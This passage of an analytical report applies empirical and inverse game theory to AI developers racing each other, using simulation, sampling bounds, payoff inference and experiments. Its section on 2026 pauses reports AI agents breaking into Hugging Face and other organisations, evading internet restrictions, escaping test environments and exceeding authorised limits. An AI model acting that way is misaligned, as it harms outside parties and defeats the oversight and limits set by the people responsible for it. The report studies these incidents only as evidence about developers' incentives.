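| **70%** | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If the others bid 30 percent, the best reply is also 30 percent, so "everyone bids 30 percent" is an equilibrium. It is the only pure-strategy equilibrium in the table, but this depends on a difference of 0.1 between two estimated payoffs, 36.9 and 36.8. If the true payoffs were in the opposite order, "everyone bids 50 percent" would also be an equilibrium. With 10,000 runs, a difference of 0.1 is reliable only if single payoffs typically lie within about 3.5 of their average (own arithmetic), which is unlikely when the values of the goods are random.

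The equilibrium also uses the lowest bid the simulation allowed. A bidder might do even better with 20 percent, but we can't tell from this table.

### Searching for better replies

Adding strategies in an arbitrary order can temporarily make the prediction worse. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* gives an example with two players and four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 give payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the other player does. Strategy 4 gives a payoff of 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself. An analyst who begins with only strategy 1 predicts that both players will use it. The true regret is 3, because either player could get 4 instead of 1 by switching to strategy 4. When the analyst adds strategy 2, the prediction changes to both players using strategy 2, and the regret rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The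 regret falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

Looking for the best reply solves this example immediately, because the best reply to strategy 1 is strategy 4. In every round, the *double oracle* method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, finds each player's best reply to the current equilibrium and adds it to the strategies being considered.

In a complicated simulator, there are too many possible strategies to try them all. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains new strategies instead. A *policy* is a strategy in the form of a program that chooses an action based on what the player has observed. The "oracle" is a training procedure that produces a good reply to given opponents. It uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and shifts toward those that earned more. A separate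 rule decides which opponents the new policy trains against, and several older methods are special cases:

- Training against the current equilibrium gives the double oracle method.
- Training against all earlier policies equally often gives *fictitious play*, a method from 1951.
- Training against only the newest policy gives *self-play*, which developers of game-playing AI often use.

Lanctot and colleagues argued that policies trained only against the current equilibrium become too specialised. One of their alternatives gives every earlier policy at least a small probability of being chosen as a training opponent. Nobody yet knows which rule for choosing opponents works best for a given game.

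Language models can also write the replies. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), the model receives the rules of a game and a summary of the opponent's average policy, then writes a new policy meant to win as often as possible against that average policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write policies as computer code, which people can read more easily than a neural network.

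Any such search can miss a better reply, in which case the analyst underestimates the regret and the equilibrium looks more stable than it is. The search is also limited to the actions that the programmer included. As in the earlier example of an inspected agreement, one extra action can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a cooperative equilibrium, but training cannot discover inspections if the simulator doesn't include them.

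### How many runs are enough?

Suppose two players have three strategies each, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The table has nine combinations with two payoffs each, or 18 entries. The analyst wants to be 95 percent confident that every entry is within 0.05 of the simulator's true average.

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that an average of independent runs is far from the true average, using only the range of possible payoffs. For one entry and m runs, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). The *union bound* adds up these probabilities to limit the chance that any of the 18 entries is wrong. The total must not exceed 0.05, which requires

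m = ln(2 × 18 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,316

runs per combination, or 11,844 in all (own arithmetic). By the 2e bound, an equilibrium of this table then has a regret of at most 0.1 in the simulator's true game.

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of runs needed. Adding strategies has little effect on the runs needed per combination but creates many more combinations. If two players have ten strategies each, the formula requires 1,798 runs for each of 100 combinations, or about 180,000 in total (own arithmetic).

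Hoeffding's inequality allows for payoffs that jump between 0 and 1. If they vary less, fewer runs are enough. A formula based on *Bennett's inequality* uses the variance as well as the range. If no payoff has a standard deviation above 0.1, the formula requires 141 runs per combination, compared with 1,316 under Hoeffding's inequality. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible, it requires 1,404, slightly more than Hoeffding's (own arithmetic). Analysts seldom know the variance in advance, so *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) estimates it from the same runs and adds a margin for the error in that estimate.

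They also test *pruning*, which is sampling in stages and dropping strategies once the data show that they can't be part of an equilibrium. In two-player games with random payoffs and 30 strategies per player, pruning reduced the number of samples by 41 percent at the strictest accuracy they tested. With five strategies per player, it increased the number by 54 percent (own arithmetic from their counts), because there were few strategies to drop and the extra stages added more samples than dropping them saved.

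Sampling error can also produce false equilibria. In *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data* (2019), Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues searched estimated payoff tables for every combination of strategies that could be an equilibrium within the margin of error. They found the game's one true pure equilibrium in all 200 trials. They also found false ones, which became less frequent as the number of runs grew.

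The *bootstrap* checks a finished table by reusing its data. For each combination, the analyst randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original runs, in which some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then rebuilds the table from these samples and calculates the regret of the original equilibrium in it. Repeating this many times shows how much the regret could vary by chance.

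*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* tests this on an auction small enough to solve exactly, with 20 simulation runs for each combination of strategies. The variance-based formula gave an upper bound of 5.63 on the payoff errors, which is too large to be useful. Resampling the payoff table 50 times gave an upper bound of 0.72 on the regret, with 95 percent confidence. The true regret was 0.01.

The bootstrap has no comparable mathematical guarantee, so Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, tested it on games with known payoffs. In one set of games, payoffs ranged from 0 to 100. With ten noisy observations per payoff, the true regret of pure equilibria was below the bootstrap's 95 percent limit in 92.4 percent of cases. With 100 observations, it was below the limit in 94.7 percent of cases, and the limit fell from 34.4 to 1.5. The limit based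 on ten observations was therefore almost as well calibrated but far less informative.

### A simulated supply chain

Some of the best-known applications come from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments between trading programs written by different research groups. In its supply-chain game, each program runs a computer manufacturer that buys parts and sells computers over a simulated year. One run took seven hours of computing time. At that speed, one processor would need more than nine years to complete the 11,844 runs in the example above (own arithmetic).

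The results were also noisy, because customer demand varied a lot from run to run. Wellman and colleagues therefore estimated how much demand affected payoffs and corrected each average for unusually high or low demand. This technique, called *control variates*, reduced the number of runs needed by up to half. Their table helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

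Vorobeychik and colleagues then used the method to test a change in the rules. Programs had been buying too many parts, and the organisers could discourage this by making storage more expensive. The researchers built a new table for each of several storage costs and found its equilibria. Higher costs reduced purchases, but no cost in the reasonable range stopped the overbuying. A government could use a simulator in the same way to compare penalties for unsafe AI development. It would need to solve the game again for each penalty, because developers would change their strategies in response.

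### Language models as players

AI agents can also be the players whose results fill the table. Leibo and colleagues did this in 2017 for social dilemmas, using agents trained by reinforcement learning. More recent studies use language models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025, counting one model with and without reasoning as two. The models played every possible line-up in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. They then played the same games under several kinds of rules meant to support cooperation:

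- repeated play with the same partner
- changing partners, with a record of each partner's past behaviour
- a mediator who can act on a player's behalf
- contracts in which players promise each other payments

The resulting table describes a *metagame* in which users choose a model to act for them, so each strategy is a model. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more than average. In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

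| Rules | Average with equal shares | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With records of past behaviour, the average was only 0.23 to 0.32, and a metagame could not be constructed because the partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four kinds of rules, so the equilibrium analysis gave no reason to expect the large differences found in measured play.

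Each line-up ran only three times. For two players choosing among six models, Hoeffding's inequality would require 1,594 runs per pairing for an error of 0.05, and three runs give no guarantee about the error (own arithmetic). This is a worst case, and behaviour that hardly varies needs few runs. For example, without added rules, all the models except the oldest defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that single line-ups may not give significant results, and rely on totals from more than 50,000 decisions. Using totals protects the figures after selection less, because a chance difference between two models can grow over 1,000 steps.

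The points in each game are still set by hand. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the other gains 2, and every model is instructed to maximise its own points. The experiment therefore measures how models pursue a given goal in a given game, but it can't establish which game developers or governments are playing because it doesn't measure what they want.

*Game of Phones* (2026) builds a similar table from conversations between language models acting as phone scammers and as "baiters" who lead scammers on. Its equilibrium calculation assumes that any gain for the scammer is an equal loss for the baiter. Simulating more conversations would not test this assumption about what the two sides value.

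### What more runs cannot correct

The RAND example from earlier shows how sampling error differs from *simulator error*, the gap between the simulator's true averages and the real payoffs. Suppose each run randomly determines which country comes first and whether a catastrophe happens, using the same invented values and an added risk of 5 percent. Racing alone is then worth 72 on average and mutual restraint 70. To be sure which is higher, the analyst must estimate each average to within 1 of its true value. This takes about 195,000 runs per combination by Hoeffding's inequality, or 33,000 by the variance-based formula (own arithmetic).

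After those runs, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the simulated game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the real chance of catastrophe is 7 percent, the real game is a stag hunt. The bootstrap would not reveal the mistake, because it resamples the same runs.

The analyst knew before the first run how much the catastrophe lowers the average payoff. If catastrophes happen by chance in 5.5 percent of the runs, the average is 1 too low, and the analyst can add the 1 back because the programmer set the probability at 5 percent. Simulation is useful for results that the programmer did not enter directly, such as who leads after five years of investment, secret progress and reactions to rivals.

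The same applies to the scoring rule, which converts the events in a run into a payoff. If the same runs are scored with a catastrophe as a loss of 300 instead of 200, the payoff from racing alone is 67 and the game becomes a stag hunt (own arithmetic). If researchers publish the events as well as the payoffs, readers can apply their own scoring rules.

Using language models as players adds another source of simulator error. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by 10 or by 0.1. This shouldn't change anyone's choice, but GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties got smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they got larger. In Vietnamese, with the smallest penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently maximised the penalties it was supposed to minimise. Newer models may not make these mistakes, but an analyst still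 has to test for them. A further question is whether language models can stand in for human decision-makers at all.

Simulation removes one kind of arbitrariness, because the same rules produce every entry in the payoff table and nobody has to choose a number for "racing alone". The modeller's assumptions are now in the simulator, and there may be more of them than there were entries in the table. But some are much easier to check than the payoff from racing alone, which nobody can observe. For example, companies can observe how their revenue changes when a rival releases a better model.

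### What would a simulator of AI developers need?

A simulator of competing AI developers would need at least the five parts in this table. The last column summarises the evidence from the previous sections.

| Part | Question | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How much faster does a developer advance if it takes less care? | Growth and leads on benchmarks, but not the effect of care |
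| Market | How does revenue depend on a developer's own capability and its rivals'? | Revenue and market shares, with conflicting estimates of the effect of rivals |
| Danger | How does the risk of catastrophe depend on capability, care and the number of racers? | Surveys of opinion about the total risk |
| Information | What does each developer know about its rivals, and how soon? | Dates of internal use and release for a few models |
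| Scoring | What are profit, leadership and catastrophe worth to the decision-makers? | Company accounts for profit, very little for the rest |

The simulator's parts also have to affect one another. A developer that falls behind may lose revenue, leaving it less money for computing power and slowing it further. This feedback is the main reason to build a simulator, because a payoff table with four symbols can't represent it. Feedback also spreads errors. If the market part exaggerates how much revenue a developer loses by falling behind, the simulator will exaggerate the reward for racing in every later year.

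The strategies would have to be more detailed than "race" and "hold back". A developer might race until it is three months ahead and then slow down, or pause only while it can verify that its rival has paused. With PSRO, the analyst could start from a few such rules and train better responses to them. But a trained policy may exploit a flaw in the simulator. For example, if the simulator calculates danger only from benchmark scores, a developer could make the danger disappear by hiding its results. Someone would have to check whether real developers could do what the policy does.

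Developers also differ from one another, so filling the table takes more simulations. With three strategies each, five interchangeable players have 21 distinct combinations, while five different players have 243. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), which simulates competing pricing programs, gives each seller its own list of strategies when the sellers differ in cost or quality. It also runs each pair of strategies from many starting states. A simulator of AI developers could likewise use one list for the leader and another for a developer that is behind, and start some runs with a narrow lead and others with a wide one.

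The uncertain parts need a range of values. Wang and colleagues did this for a financial market in 2021, finding the equilibria for 36 versions with and without a trader who tries to manipulate prices. If each version were a game of the size used above, with two players and three strategies each, 36 versions would take about 426,000 runs (own arithmetic). Gatchel and Wiedenbeck showed in 2023 how to reduce the number of runs needed by fitting one statistical model to a family of games, so that runs of one version also improve the estimates for the others.

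In a simulation of AI developers, the versions could differ in the chance of catastrophe, the speed gained by taking less care, and the delay before rivals notice progress. The analyst could then report the values at which the equilibrium changes. The most useful quantity to measure next would be one whose plausible range includes such a value. This works only for assumptions that the programmer thinks to vary. If the first racer creates the full danger in every version, as in the RAND table, none of the versions will show what happens when a second racer adds to the danger.

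## Can payoffs be inferred from what AI developers and states do?

A simulator can calculate who would lead after five years, but its programmer still has to enter how much the people in charge value leading, which nobody can observe directly. Economists have a similar problem with ordinary firms, which seldom reveal their costs and margins. One solution is to assume that the firms' observed behaviour is an equilibrium and look for payoffs that would make it one. Computer scientists call the general problem *inverse game theory*, and economists call this approach *structural estimation* when they fit a full model of the game to data.

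### Entry games

The best-known early applications concern firms deciding whether to enter a market. *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) examines how quickly competition reduces profits. Bresnahan and Reiss could not observe profit margins, so they counted firms in 202 isolated American towns and five lines of business, including dentists and plumbers. If a town has exactly two dentists, then presumably two can cover their costs there and a third could not. By comparing towns of different sizes, they estimated the population needed to support one firm, two firms and so on.

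The number of customers each firm needs to break even equals its fixed costs divided by its profit per customer. If that number rises when another firm enters, each customer has become less profitable. In Bresnahan and Reiss's example, a single firm needs 2,000 customers, and each firm in a perfectly competitive market needs 4,000. A fourth firm that waits until the town has 16,000 customers must expect full competition, while one that enters at 8,000 must expect to join a cartel. In the real towns they studied, almost all the change in customers needed per firm came with the second and third firms.

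Firm counts show changes in competition but not its level. If four firms need as many customers each as three did, the same data could mean that competition was already perfect or that a cartel survived the fourth firm's entry.

Payoffs also may not determine which firm enters a market. Suppose each of two airlines would gain 4 by serving a route alone and lose 1 if both served it (invented values). This is a game of chicken, so exactly one airline will enter, but it could be either. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model *incomplete*. Before that paper, economists had usually added assumptions so that only one equilibrium remained.

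The alternative is to work with bounds. Suppose, again with invented values, that a set of payoffs implies that on 30 percent of routes only airline 1 can enter profitably, and that on another 20 percent either airline can, but not both. Airline 1 must then serve between 30 and 50 percent of routes alone. These payoffs are compatible with an observed share of 45 percent but not 55 percent.

Ciliberto and Tamer (2009) took this approach in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*. They let each airline affect each of its competitors differently and made no assumption about which equilibrium the airlines would choose. They obtained a set of payoff parameters that fit the data, not a single estimate. Payoffs are *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine them exactly, and *partially identified*, as here, if such data would only narrow them to a set.

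### Why so many payoffs fit

In 2015, Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers studied how a computer can find payoffs that explain an observed equilibrium in games with a compact description. Once the analyst knows how the players behave, every equilibrium condition becomes a linear inequality requiring that the action a player uses give a payoff at least as high as each alternative would. Computers solve large systems of such inequalities quickly, but too many payoff tables satisfy them for the analyst to tell which one is correct.

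A payoff table of zeros is consistent with any observed behaviour. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that players who get the same payoff whatever happens have no reason to change their behaviour, so any behaviour is an equilibrium. The usual remedy, which Kuleshov and Schrijvers also used, is to assume a form for the payoffs with a few unknown parameters, such as the RAND table.

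Excluding the zeros still leaves an ambiguity that matters for treaties. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each player and mutual racing 2. Suppose 1.5 is added to both payoffs that a player can get when the rival races. Racing still beats holding back by as much as before, so nobody's behaviour changes. But mutual racing is now worth 3.5, more than mutual restraint, and the game is deadlock. An analyst therefore cannot tell from two developers' choices between racing and holding back in this table, however many are observed, whether both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

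A country's decision whether to sign an inspected agreement, as in the earlier example, could reveal whether it prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Racing does not reveal this preference, so offers and refusals of verifiable agreements are better evidence of it than any amount of racing, provided the agreement would bind.

Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016), in *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, calculate how far apart the two most different games in the compatible set are. If this distance is large, the analyst has learned little from the observations. They also describe two kinds of extra information that can shrink the set. One is the players' average payoffs, such as the quarterly revenue of two competing firms, which would rule out the table of zeros. The other is a known change to the payoffs, such as a tax. For example,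 if a developer keeps racing after a government imposes a penalty of 5 for racing, racing must have been worth at least 5 more than holding back before the penalty. AI companies' accounts supply some information about average payoffs, but there is not yet a penalty of known size for racing.

### Players who sometimes choose the worse action

In an exact Nash equilibrium, a player never chooses a worse action, even rarely. If payoffs never changed, a single pause by a company that normally races would therefore prove that pausing and racing are equally good for it. Quantal response equilibrium avoids this implausible conclusion. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe it as a game in which each player misjudges the value of every action by a random amount and then picks the one that looks best. Under a standard assumption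 about these errors, the probability p of racing satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λ × (expected payoff from racing − expected payoff from holding back).

Here λ is the *precision*. When λ is zero, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player chooses the better action more reliably.

If a developer races 80 percent of the time, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39. The payoff difference could then be 1 with a precision of 1.39, or 100 with a precision of 0.0139. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) points out that an analyst cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake. For zero-sum games, the paper shows that the analyst can tell them apart by fixing the overall size of the payoffs in advance, as long as the players do not choose uniformly at random and their behaviour supplies enough independent equations.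 If the assumed size is wrong, the *relative* sizes of the payoffs are still correct.

The relative sizes of the payoffs are enough to classify the RAND game. Suppose a country races 80 percent of the time after its rival has visibly held back and 95 percent of the time after its rival has raced (invented frequencies). In the RAND table, racing gains the country the first-mover margin minus c in the first case and the whole margin in the second. Taking the log odds of each frequency, λ × (margin − c) is 1.39 and λ × margin is 2.94. Dividing one by the other removes λ and puts c at 53 percent of the margin, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

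This calculation works only if precision is the same in both cases and the RAND form is correct. If a second racer adds to the danger, there is one more unknown and no equation to determine it, so the analyst could conclude only that racing has the higher payoff in both cases.

### How many observations would it take?

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how much data an analyst needs to estimate the whole set of compatible payoffs. In their model, two players with n actions each repeatedly play a fixed equilibrium of an unknown game, and the analyst sees only their actions. The estimated set is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in it is within ε of a table in the true set, and vice versa.

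If players are assumed to play an exact equilibrium, no amount of data is enough in general to infer their payoffs. Suppose developer B always races. If A always races too, racing must be at least as good for A as holding back. But if A holds back once in a million rounds, the two actions must be equally good for A. The two cases allow very different payoffs, but a thousand rounds would almost certainly look the same in both. The problem becomes solvable if the analyst knows that players use each of their actions with at least some minimum probability.

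It also becomes solvable if the players are only in an approximate equilibrium, with regrets of up to α. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for small ε, the number of observations must then grow in proportion to

(n + ln(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and that a simple procedure achieves this rate. It counts how often each player took each action, and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an approximate equilibrium. With payoffs between −1 and 1, two actions each, 95 percent confidence and both ε and α at 0.1, the formula gives 5,000, up to a constant factor (own arithmetic). A developer that decides every quarter whether to race has made about 15 decisions since the start of 2023.

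Those results assume that each round is a separate game with the same payoffs. AI developers also consider their future position, which makes their payoffs even harder to infer from their choices. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies games in which today's actions change tomorrow's situation. In these games, a firm's choice reflects its current profit plus the value of the position it moves into, both averaged over what the rival might do.

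Averaging over the rival's behaviour can hide which class of game a developer is playing. Suppose two developers each have a precision of 1.39 and face a rival that races half the time. If future payoffs are ignored, the first gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does. The second loses 1 by racing if its rival holds back and gains 3 if its rival races, as in a stag hunt. Racing gains both developers 1 on average, so both race 80 percent of the time. Their behaviour would differ only if their rivals raced more or less often. The next table gives this report's own calculations with these invented values.

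| How often the rival races | Racing is dominant | Stag hunt | Choices needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | races 80% | races 80% | No number is enough |
| 51% | races 80% | races 80.9% | About 8,000 |
| 20% | races 80% | races 43% | About 5 |

The last column gives the number of choices at which the 95 percent margin of error equals the difference between the two developers.

Liu and Lin calculate how many different *policies* a firm's rival must follow before the firm's payoffs can be identified. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. If there are M situations and K independent ways in which the rivals' actions can enter the payoff, the minimum is (MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up. Their smallest example has two situations, two actions for the firm and two for its rival. That makes eight payoffs but only seven unknowns, since adding a constant to all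 eight changes nothing. By the formula, the rival must follow at least three policies. The analyst must also observe two different *transition laws*, the rules by which actions lead from one situation to the next. Three policies provide only six equations under one law, but twelve under two, of which seven are independent. Two policies are never enough, however many transition laws the analyst observes.

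More rivals can sharply raise the number of policy environments needed to infer payoffs. For a developer with four rivals that each either race or hold back, three environments are enough if only the number of racers matters and each racer adds the same amount. Six are needed if each rival has its own separate effect, and 17 if the effects can combine in any way. These figures are this report's own calculations from the paper's formula and assume at least 16 situations.

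Even with enough policies, an analyst may learn almost nothing if the policies are similar. Racing probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies, but they leave the analyst in the position of the table's second row. Liu and Lin prove that if rivals' behaviour varies a tenth as much, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data. If the payoff depends on two rivals jointly, the analyst needs about 10,000 times as much. In a three-developer version of the RAND game, c is a joint effect of this kind, because a developer's own racing adds danger only if *both* rivals hold back.

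Liu and Lin illustrate the problem with American Airlines and Southwest, on 241 routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 quarterly observations, so the data contain few cases of American without its rival. American's observed behaviour spans 8.9 units on the logit scale, which is the left-hand side of the formula above. That is about the distance between entering 1 percent and 99 percent of the time. The best-measured payoff difference that depends on Southwest has a confidence interval 52.7 units wide, and narrowing it to 8.9 units would take roughly 35 times as much independent information. Payoffs that do not depend on Southwest also fit the data. Liu and Lin present this as a test of what can be learned from the data, not as an estimate of Southwest's effect on American.

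### What joint racing reveals about AI

"Both race" is an equilibrium of the RAND game whether or not the margin exceeds c. Years of joint racing therefore show only that coming first is worth at least as much as coming second. They are consistent with any positive c, so the game could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

With two players, a rival's pause would be much more informative. If a country keeps racing after its rival pauses, the margin is at least c, and if it pauses too, the margin is at most c. These inferences hold only if the country knows about the rival's pause, expects it to last, and has time to change course.

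A developer's decision to pause while others race is also informative, because holding back alone is never the better choice in the RAND form. If a developer does it anyway, the form must be missing something. That could be the danger the developer would add by racing, as in the chicken example, or a private cost of racing, such as lawsuits, that its rivals don't face. Either way, the developer judges this danger or cost to be at least as large as the margin it gives up.

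### Pauses and policy changes in 2026

Between February and early October 2026, the two leading US developers made several such decisions.

Anthropic changed its rules first. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Such a rule is more informative than a single action because it specifies what the company would do in situations that have not occurred. The new rule fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which slowing down reduces the danger only for the firm in front, and the region of Roussel and colleagues' model in which the frontrunner pauses. If Anthropic is sincere, the rule excludes payoffs under which the company would always prefer to pause when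 safeguards are inadequate.

OpenAI's first pause followed a security failure in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

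Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted some external security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause, in late September, was broader. It stopped other training and tool use by the company's most capable models, and OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's September 2026 report traced the decision to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

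| Decision | Payoffs it fits | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes its pause pledge conditional | Racing is better against a close rival; pausing may be better with a large lead | Legal exposure from a promise it might break; admitting what it would have done anyway |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Its own training adds danger worth more than a short delay | Repairing a security failure; limiting lawsuits and bad publicity |
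| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | The same, or a preference for restraint when a rival is restrained | Its own break-ins; not wanting to look less careful than OpenAI |
| OpenAI's wider pause and shelved release | Its own added danger outweighs a longer delay | A product too unreliable to sell; pressure from investigators |

Repair seems the most likely explanation for August. Both companies had just discovered that their agents could escape from test environments, and OpenAI resumed its largest run within weeks. A developer with purely commercial aims would have had reason to do the same.

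The cost of a pause puts a lower limit on what the company expected to gain from it. If progress triples a company's revenue every year, two weeks without any progress would lower its later revenue by about 4 percent (own arithmetic with an invented growth rate). OpenAI stopped only part of its training, so it gave up less. The choice to pause gives information only about the total benefit the company expected, not about how much of it came from a lower risk of catastrophe and how much from a lower risk of being sued. That division matters for a model because a catastrophe would also harm the company's rivals.

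The September pause is stronger evidence that OpenAI thought continuing would leave it much worse off, because the pause had no fixed end and delayed a product. But legal pressure had also increased by then. A US senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters reported at the end of September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.

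The rivals' next moves are weak evidence about their payoffs. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, two weeks after OpenAI announced its first pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, days after the second. Companies prepare such releases over months, so these launches cannot have been replies to the pauses. Better evidence would be how much computing power each company assigned to training in the weeks after it learned of a rival's pause, but outsiders do not know this. A two-week pause also gave rivals little reason to react, because at 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about half a point (own arithmetic).

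In one clear case, a developer responded to a rival's move. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress and committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI had pledged to match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's September 2026 report, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Altman's pledge fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma, because letting evaluators in does not oblige a company to slow down, and refusing would have looked bad.

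### Few players, changing payoffs and secrecy

Bresnahan and Reiss could compare 202 towns, but the AI industry is a single market with a handful of leading developers, and an analyst who pools their decisions has to assume that they all have the same payoffs. The simplest test, of whether a developer's margin exceeds c, works only if all of its rivals pause, which has not happened. When OpenAI paused, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers were still racing, so Anthropic's best reply in the RAND form was to race whatever the size of c, as in the earlier example of a third developer.

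Liu and Lin's method also requires payoffs to stay the same while rivals' behaviour varies. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew so fast in 2026 that a decision in February and one in September were made under different payoffs. The pauses add to the problem because the incidents that caused them also gave rivals new information about the danger. If a rival had slowed down after the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst could not have told whether it was responding to OpenAI's restraint or had raised its own estimate of the risk.

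A pause that a developer did not choose would avoid this problem. For example, if a court stopped one company's training for six months over a copyright dispute, its rivals would see it pause without learning anything new about safety. Because only one company had stopped, their response would show how much they value a larger lead, but it would still not reveal c.

Secrecy removes some of the evidence and distorts the rest. Anthropic described its pause of several weeks only at the end of August. A rival cannot respond to a pause it does not know about, so an analyst may mistake a decision made in ignorance of the pause for a response to it. Companies also choose what to disclose, so an analyst who sees only announced pauses will miss quiet slowdowns and any secret acceleration, and will overestimate how much restraint depends on incidents that become public.

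Finally, the method assumes that the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. Companies that are still learning what their systems can do may not have reached one. Barbara and colleagues mention work on advertising auctions in which Nekipelov and co-authors assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have little regret over time. That assumption is easier to believe, but using it requires a long record of similar decisions, which auctions produce every day and AI development does not.

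States' actions provide even less evidence about payoffs. The problem of the remaining rivals is smaller because the United States and China are only two players, but neither has held back as a country, so neither has shown how it would respond if the other did. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to a regular dialogue. Both steps require little of either government and leave both free to race. A government would take them in a stag hunt to build trust, in chicken to avoid a collision, and in a prisoner's dilemma because talking does no harm. An offer to accept inspections would reveal more about a government's payoffs.

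## What do experiments with people and language models add?

Researchers can't separate how much a player has at stake from how carefully the player chooses by observing behaviour alone. In a laboratory experiment, they know the stakes because they set them.

### Induced payoffs

An experimenter *induces* payoffs by paying participants according to a table they have all seen. According to the economist Vernon Smith, who developed the theory from 1976 onwards, this works if participants want more money, their pay depends on what they do, and the money matters more to them than boredom, kindness or the pleasure of winning. If these conditions hold, the table contains the participants' real payoffs, and their choices show how people respond to such payoffs.

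Experiments fill some of the gaps that field data leave. If an experimenter pays participants exactly 1 more for racing and they race 80 percent of the time, their precision is 1.39. The experimenter knows the stakes, which had to be guessed in the earlier example. The experimenter can also program the rival to pause, then watch what participants do next.

But the experimenter chooses induced payoffs, so they aren't evidence of what real developers want. If the instructions set up a prisoner's dilemma, participants will play that game even if OpenAI and Google aren't in one.

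### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid online participants to play two companies racing for "technological supremacy". The payoffs follow the hand-specified model that Han and colleagues published in 2019. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

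- Safe development moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe development by 1.5.
- In each round, two safe companies earn 1 point each and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If their choices differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with a probability of 20 percent, so the average length is nine rounds.
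- The company with the most steps at the end gets 100 points. Tied companies get 50 each.
- A company that wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned in the race. The probability is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the participant's group.

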